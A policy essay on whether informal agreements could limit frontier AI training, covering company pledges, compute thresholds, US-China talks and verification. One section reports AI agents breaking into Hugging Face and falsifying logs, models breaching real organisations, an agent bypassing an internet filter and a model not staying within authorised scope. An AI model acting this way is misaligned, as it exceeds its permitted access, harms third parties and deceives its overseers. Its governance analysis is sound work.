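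Anthropic argued that tests were too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. It had hoped governments would follow with rules of their own, but they had not, and it said one company could not meet the strictest security requirements without help. Its main argument was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company would not have helped anyone by stopping training.

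Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, took the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without a clear line, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another objection is that the new condition lets Anthropic continue in a close race, when every developer is most tempted to cut corners.

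Anthropic's reasoning fits the theory of restraint problems fairly well, because its old pledge committed it to hold back even if its rivals did not. But the pledge failed the first test, which is whether the actor that sets a standard follows it against its own interests. Nobody else had broken the pledge, yet Anthropic gave it up when it expected keeping it to become burdensome.

### The pauses of 2026

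Companies nevertheless paused some of their training a few months later. In July, during what VOA, the American broadcaster, calls a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents were probably responsible. It then paused part of its *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

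On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. It stopped all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the decision to an agent in training that bypassed an internet filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government sites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release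 in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

The August hold has ended. OpenAI gave no end date for the September pause, saying it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. Only OpenAI can judge whether it has met that condition, so outsiders depend on the company to say when the pause is over.

The pauses show that companies will sometimes give up training time while competing with rivals. Anthropic paused six months after it withdrew its promise, so the wording of a policy may be a poor guide to what a company will do. But an agent that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations, and a company might well stop to fix that even without a standard. The pauses also did not bind rivals. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon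 on 30 September. Meta said it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

The two companies' slowness to notice is also worrying for any limit that depends on detection. If a developer can take a week or several months to discover what its own agents did, a rival government is unlikely to find out sooner.

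### The same number in several laws

Governments have used the amount of compute in a training run to decide which developers must give them information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, more than any model then known had used. The European Union chose 10^25 for its AI Act, and California and New York later copied the executive order's threshold.

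| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Report serious incidents; the largest companies must publish a safety framework and follow it | In force since January 2026 |
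| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | In force from January 2027 |

Developers that pass these thresholds must file documents, but they may keep scaling from 10^26 operations to 10^27 if they do so. xAI's original cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, would reach 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about a month. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25.

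The 10^26 threshold spread as a focal point does. It was round and already familiar, and legislators in California and New York had more to gain from matching each other than from finding a slightly better number. In 1863, the states that copied the British code of lights made their captains do the same thing, but governments that copy a compute threshold can attach different duties to it. They may also count compute differently. California includes later fine-tuning in the total, and EU guidance also includes compute used to generate artificial training data. A shared threshold therefore helps governments decide whom to regulate, but it becomes a shared rule only if the duties match too.

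Efficiency gains have also made these thresholds less effective. At the estimated 2.8-fold yearly improvement in training efficiency for language models, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take less than half of the EU's threshold three years later. The European Commission can partly correct for this by changing its threshold or by regulating a model below it that it judges risky enough.

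The threshold did badly on the first test, because the American government abandoned its own order after less than fifteen months. It has held up better when challenged. California adopted the figure eight months after President Trump revoked the order, and New York kept it after he told the Justice Department in December 2025 to contest state AI laws in court. By then, however, the figure was part of binding domestic law, so its survival is little evidence of whether developers would report their training runs if no law required it.

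California's law has also given some force to the companies' own promises. A large developer can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the change with reasons and follow the current version. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the requirement applied more narrowly. The law had turned a dispute about a voluntary document into a legal one, much as published rules on ships' lights gave the owners of the *Scotia* something to rely on in court.

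### What companies and governments have signed

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. More than twenty companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

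Under the safety chapter, companies must decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and they may continue developing a model only if its risks stay within that level. By signing, Anthropic promised to stop development in some circumstances, seven months before it dropped its own promise to do so. The two decisions are compatible on paper because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Meta refused to sign, but this is a smaller challenge than it appears because Meta must still obey the AI Act to offer its models in Europe. The other companies' signatures are weak evidence for informal standards, since those companies were choosing how to comply with a law that would have applied whether or not they signed.

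The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has much wider support. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed it at the close of a summit there. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier. The governments in New Delhi reached agreement by concentrating on access to AI, skills and economic benefits. The text is voluntary and doesn't limit training, so a developer could hardly break it. It is a political commitment without a rule definite enough for any of the three tests.

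On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Amazon and Microsoft, which own or rent out a large share of the world's AI compute, did not sign.

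The accord could become more useful than a list of principles because outsiders can check whether a company has an auditor. But having an auditor, like having ballast tanks on a tanker, is only a proxy for what the rule is meant to achieve. The accord's usefulness depends largely on what auditors may see and whether they publish it. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that the Trump administration has also arranged to examine frontier models before release, but that participation is voluntary and the benchmarking is classified. Two months after the signing, no company is publicly known to have given up anything valuable because of the accord.

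### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The oldest understanding between the American and Chinese governments on AI concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. China's official summary of the meeting made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Neither government is known to have broken this understanding or to have wanted to. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, and few leaders would willingly let AI make such a decision. Compliance is also nearly impossible to check, since a foreign government cannot inspect the software used in nuclear command.

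Broader talks about AI have stopped and started. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for what China called the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue. They exchanged views on risks, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions (Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024)). In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a dialogue on AI, which it also called the first, held during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)).

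A few days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports both points and says the next round of talks will be in November. The White House published the same points but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

It is less certain whether the dialogue has met again. In *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting that day. The newspaper also reported that He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led the September talks. Both are far more senior than the officials who went to Geneva. The talks are part of the two countries' trade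 negotiations, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt them.

The incident channel addresses a coordination problem. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, both governments would gain from a quick way to establish that it was not an American attack. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

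Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents and employ technical staff to run the channel. The United States has only part of this, because California's law sends reports to a state agency. Even with good reporting at home, a government may hesitate to admit an accident that reveals what its most advanced models can do.

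The terms of the newest understanding are the hardest to establish. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary did not mention limits on military systems.

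China has not publicly contradicted Bessent, but Xi's words could support Bessent's account or be a general remark about safety. Bessent also described two rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. Under the second rule, a commander could approve an offensive and leave every strike to software. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

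An unwritten understanding can restrain governments, as the tacit side of the postwar gold arrangement did for some years, but the military understanding is just as vague. Experience with autonomous weapons is not encouraging either. Chesterman writes that in years of UN talks, governments tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding commitments as they became more able to deploy such weapons.

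None of these understandings covers the training of AI models. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would come closer to covering training. Three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened its controls on renting chips to Chinese companies, and China objected. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

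### The states and companies in the room

Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI, while a hundred countries had joined none. The New Delhi Declaration has since brought in many more governments, but it is also among the least demanding texts. Chesterman partly defends starting with wide participation and weak duties, as international human rights norms did, but he doubts there will be as much time to strengthen them for AI.

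China uses other countries' exclusion as a diplomatic argument. When a reporter asked whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the talks but said the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China gives up little by calling for a larger UN role while the UN has no power over training, and the call appeals to the many governments that neither superpower has consulted.

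Chesterman argues more broadly that even the governments that take part lack control over much of what matters, because companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed to making their digital technology laws comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. States still have a great deal of power over companies, as American chip controls show. But Chesterman thinks the governments and companies that hold power over AI have little incentive to use it for a common purpose.

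The countries left out could not exceed a high training limit today, so their absence does not weaken the existing standards much. Their absence matters more for fairness, because they will live with the models that others train. It may also matter later if training becomes cheap enough for some of them to build powerful models.

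## Could an unwritten limit on AI training hold?

A shared format for reporting serious AI incidents could probably work without a treaty, because most developers and governments would gain from using it. A cap on the size of training runs would be much harder to maintain. Outsiders can find large data centres but cannot see what the chips inside are computing, and a developer that secretly exceeded the cap might gain a permanent lead.

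### Two standards compared

Two hypothetical agreements between developers are specific enough to check against the six conditions that help standards last. In the first, developers agree to tell their governments within three days when one of their models breaks into someone else's computers or causes serious harm. They all report the same details, and governments pass on any report that concerns another country. In the second, developers agree never to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in California's and New York's laws.

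| Condition | Incident reports | Cap on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each actor gains by matching the others | Mostly | No, each may gain most by exceeding the cap alone |
| Others detect breaches in time | Often, if the incident has an outside victim | Uncertain |
| Few capable actors, now and later | Matters little | Few now, more as training gets cheaper |
| Someone can deny outsiders something they need | Matters little | Advanced chips, though China is buying few |
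| Those who set the rule follow it | Cheap in most cases | Costly for the leading developers |
| Anyone can recognise a breach | Only once governments define an incident | Yes on paper, but the number means less each year |

The reporting format resembles the signals that ships exchange. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the American and Chinese governments to focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The country whose model caused the accident would want to explain it before the other side retaliated, and the victim would want to know whether more attacks were coming. The United States and Russia still warn each other of missile launches for similar reasons.

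Reporting accidents also depends partly on restraint, because a developer may prefer to hide one that embarrasses it or reveals a weakness. Hiding an accident is harder when there is a victim. Australia, for example, announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A voluntary standard would probably bring in fewer reports of accidents that stay inside a laboratory, because they have no outside witnesses. Governments also have to trust each other with what they learn. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that whether the planned American-Chinese incident channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. In mid-November 2026 the channel was still not operating, and the governments relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord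 ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

The closest parallel to a training cap is the moratorium on nuclear tests, but the United States gave up little by stopping its tests, and instruments on other continents can detect a large one. An American developer that limited its training runs to 10^27 operations would give up one of its main ways of staying ahead, and no instrument abroad would detect a rival's larger run.

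The two governments also have different reasons to distrust a cap. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that states hesitate to sacrifice a technological lead. A cap would reduce the United States' lead, while Chinese officials fear that it would preserve that lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls.

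### What can outsiders see?

A government without inspection rights can learn a good deal about a rival's computing capacity. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made advanced processors, so sales and customs records show roughly where most chips go, although smugglers have supplied perhaps a third of China's compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists other sources, including whistleblowers, data-centre suppliers' records, and satellite images. Infrared images are useful because chips give off heat wherever they are installed.

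A government that watched power lines and construction sites could hardly miss training on this scale, because it uses so much electricity. Reaching 10^27 operations in three months would take about 330,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. The chips alone would draw about 230 megawatts, enough for nearly 200,000 American homes, though newer chips would need less.

All of these methods reveal capacity, which is a poor guide to how a data centre is used. Developers train models and run finished ones for customers in the same kind of building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state that controls its data centres could disguise training as customer work. Classification software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when the computers' owner cooperated and supplied detailed data. Even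 at that accuracy, if the software misclassified training and other work at the same rate, a government watching 200 innocent sites would get about ten false alarms each time it checked, any of which could end a restraint agreement as easily as a real breach.

A developer could also split a run among many sites. Thirty data centres could share the run described above with about 11,000 chips each, and each site would draw less than 8 megawatts, too little to stand out. Splitting slows training because the sites must keep exchanging data. In the public examples so far, start-ups have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the leading models have. But the methods are improving, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that it may be hard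 to exempt even sites with a few hundred chips. Whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip would still help, because neither depends on finding one large building.

Better algorithms let a developer defeat the purpose of the cap without breaking it. Like the thresholds in existing laws, a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year. Developers can also get around the cap through distillation, or by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering a cap whenever a new model matches earlier test scores with less compute. A treaty body could have the authority to do that, but under an informal standard the actors would have to agree on every reduction, and each one would be another chance for somebody to leave.

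### How ready are the hardware checks?

AI chips could in principle report how they are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of AI chips by how close each is to practical use. The methods available now are mostly administrative, such as cloud companies' billing records, power meters, export licences and visits by inspectors. The methods that rivals would most need under a treaty are the least mature.

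| Check | What it would show | Readiness in Ansari's review |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | That a site is doing heavy computing | Available, but imprecise |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are on a site | Available, with the host's consent |
| Chip location | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Meter on each chip | How many operations it has performed | Needs research and development |
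| Proof of training | How a developer produced a given model | Needs research and development |
| Approval by several governments before a run starts | That all of them consented | Speculative |

A meter would come closest to measuring what the cap limits. One design spreads 10,000 tiny security blocks across each chip. Each block holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and when it runs out, the chip stops unless its owner gets a new authorisation. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years to deploy them widely. If they started at the end of 2026, they would finish between 2032 and 2034.

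The H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. The chip can also prove to an outsider what software it is running, but the versions of this feature that Ansari reviewed worked only on a single chip, while a frontier training run uses many thousands.

Locating chips is easier. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. A quick reply proves the chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. A network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The network would help catch smugglers but would not show what a chip was computing.

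Another approach is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, since training a large model requires more data exchange than running one. Such a limit would let inspectors check equipment instead of conduct, as separate ballast tanks do on tankers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the idea promising but notes many drawbacks. Ansari rates the version built into chips as speculative, partly because developers are learning to train models with less communication between chips.

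Hardware for checking training runs could be useful before every chip has it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes fitting a tamper-proof processor to the chips in the data centres that train the most powerful models. Other governments could then check that every publicly available model came from a reported run. The proposal does not cover data centres without the hardware, and if a government kept its best model secret, others would have no model to check against the reported runs. The hardware would therefore restrain companies that sell their models better than it would restrain a military programme.

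### What the detection lag implies

The restraint formula shows how much these limits on detection might matter. Suppose two rivals each get 3 a month while both respect the cap, and 1 a month after both abandon it. A month's delay reduces the value of a gain by 5 per cent, so *d* is 0.95. A rival that secretly exceeds the cap gets 5 a month if the prize is ordinary, or 20 if it is very large, until the other responds. Respecting the cap is worth 60 in total.

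| Time until the other side responds | Value of cheating for the ordinary prize | Value of cheating for the large prize |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 24 | 39 |
| Six months | 41 | 121 |

For the ordinary prize, both sides do better to comply whether the response takes one month or six. For the large prize, they comply if the response comes within a month but not if it takes six.

These numbers illustrate how the variables interact and do not forecast what any government would do. The payoffs are assumptions, and so are both lags, because there seems to be no published measurement of how long a hidden training run would take to detect.

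The lag also includes the time the other side takes to respond after detection. Suppose a forbidden run takes three months and a rival discovers it after one. If the rival can stop the run immediately, the cheater gains nothing. If the rival can only start its own three-month run, the cheater finishes a month ahead. Refusing to sell the cheater more chips would not stop a run on the chips it already had. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore ask whether states could disrupt a forbidden programme between its discovery and its success, by conventional force if necessary, but a voluntary standard gives nobody permission to do so.

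The calculation also assumes that retaliation works, which is too optimistic if the prize is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a single breach involving advanced AI might make future retaliation impossible. If the cheat could keep 4 a month after discovery, more than it got by complying, cheating for the large prize would be worth 96 even with a one-month lag. No later response would be quick enough to deter it, so the others would have to prevent the training run or stop it before it succeeded.

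### Start with a promise, a club or a treaty?

Supporters of an informal start can point out that governments could begin at once and learn which checks work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how case-by-case checks on informal norms could later grow into a formal agreement. Incident reporting would be a natural first step because technical staff from both governments would get to know each other. Sullivan described the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons as "a breaking of the seal" for talks on AI.

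An informal cap on training would have to hold until a treaty replaced it, which could take years, and the leader might have more to lose with each year of negotiation. Emery-Xu and colleagues think limits with verification may be easiest to introduce before one country gets too far ahead. Informal standards are therefore much more convincing for incident reports, which can improve slowly, than for a cap, which would be under strain from the first day.

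A club would offer outsiders something in return for following its rules. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and a companion agreement under which only certified countries could import advanced chips. He notes that each dual-use good the nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. With so few suppliers, undercutting should be easier to prevent.

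Part of a club already exists. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It deals mainly with theft, smuggling and secure infrastructure. The Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based, did not sign, so the group lacks two governments that a chip club would need. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

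The greater difficulty is that the club's offer works best on the countries least able to exceed a cap. Malaysia or Brazil might well adopt safety rules in exchange for chips, but China has shown little interest even in the advanced chips it is allowed to buy. The club also couldn't easily deny chips to its most powerful member. It could therefore bind many outsiders without restraining the two largest trainers of AI models.

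Supporters of a binding treaty reply that a limit nobody can check invites cheating. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global "pause button" that combines a chip registry, licences, export controls and hardware that stops a run at the cap. They argue that verification has to accompany enforcement, or violators will continue in secret. Inspectors could begin before the special hardware is ready, since counting chips and looking for hidden rooms require no new technology. If inspections cut the lag from six months to one, the failing case in the table would become workable.

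Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that they lack both the political will and the technology for their plan. The Straits Times reports that Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

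Emery-Xu and colleagues add that great powers have not accepted inspections as intrusive as those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out in smaller states. This is true of weapons development, but American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases until 2020 to count deployed weapons. Neither side asked to see the other's research. A treaty limiting the number of chips at each site would therefore have a better precedent than one requiring governments to reveal what the chips were computing.

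### Can any limit on a decisive technology last?

Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The apparent exceptions support this finding. States banned biological weapons in 1972, when British analysts thought the weapons added little to the deterrent value of the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union broke the ban anyway. Another 1972 treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, but the United States withdrew after the technology began to look useful.

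They also warn that a cap could do harm. If one developer's large lead would discourage the others from racing, a cap might prolong the race by keeping everyone close together, which would tempt more developers to cheat or neglect safety. This warning depends on whether the leader would use its position responsibly, and one of the rivals' fears would be that it would not.

The historical argument is strong but not conclusive. It rests on a small sample, because few technologies have been decisive. A cap on training would also leave governments free to use every model below it, so they would give up less than if they renounced a whole class of weapon. If existing models could do most of what a government wanted, they would be the kind of substitute that earlier limits depended on.

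A better reply is that a very powerful model might endanger whoever trains it. OpenAI has already lost control of its own agents, whereas a state that secretly built more missiles did not expect to lose control of them. If a government in the example above thought a run above the cap had a 60 per cent chance of gaining it nothing while it cheated, its average gain would fall from 20 to 8 a month, and it would do better to comply even with a six-month lag.

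Shared fear could therefore support a cap as much as faster detection would, provided that a violator still lost its advantage once discovered. But governments would have to believe in the danger at the same time, and keep believing in it when a rival seemed about to win. In May 2026, concern over Anthropic's Mythos model led both governments to consider reviving their talks, according to the Los Angeles Times. In September, however, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

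### Can companies hold a limit without their governments?

Scientists have occasionally restrained themselves before governments acted. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and their colleagues largely observed it until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced safety rules the following year. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that scientists were the most determined to end the pause. They think professional pressure can influence research slightly but is too weak when an invention would make a company enormously rich or shift the balance of power, and AI may do both.

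Leaders of the main American developers have nevertheless called for a coordinated slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the industry to slow down until safety research caught up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that his first proposed step was to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to each company. This form of inspection would not need a treaty, and it could help companies detect sooner when one of them broke the limit. It would do less to reassure a foreign government, which would have no particular reason to trust evaluators chosen by a rival country's companies.

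Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*, the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down alone but say that competitors cannot legally agree to do so. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the plaintiffs argue that subscribers would get worse products for the same price.

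Lawyers disagree about whether safety would justify such an agreement. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, says that competition economists look first at whether output falls and only then at the motive. He thinks the companies would be on safer legal ground if they developed common safety procedures and let any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and competition in the long run. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports both views and cites the European Union's fines of about $1 billion on carmakers that had agreed not to reduce emissions further than the law required. AI companies would say that they, unlike the carmakers, were doing more for the public, but in both cases competitors would have agreed to hold back a product.

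Competition law treats the two test cases differently. In 2014 American regulators explained that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, which would cover much of what an incident report contains. A cap on training belongs with agreements on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates, which the article says the 2014 statement does not necessarily protect.

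The government could remove the obstacle but has shown little interest in doing so. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competitors. The French developer Mistral made a similar accusation. The suspicion is reasonable because a cap set just above the leaders' current models could preserve their lead.

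According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, regulators withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidelines, and companies can already ask it to review a specific plan. Altman has said that companies don't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

Without an exemption from competition law, companies would struggle to exchange conditional promises, which is how restraint is usually sustained. Under SALT II, each superpower promised to keep to the limits as long as the other did. If OpenAI told Google that it would stop at 10^27 operations as long as Google did too, the message could become evidence of an illegal agreement. Each company can safely set only its own limit, without any assurance from the others, and that kind of limit is the hardest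 to keep. Anthropic set one in 2023 but later decided that it could not stop alone.

Even with legal protection, the companies would need every serious rival to join them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has not endorsed a joint slowdown. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". If only the leading American developers stopped, the best Chinese models could catch up within about half a year.
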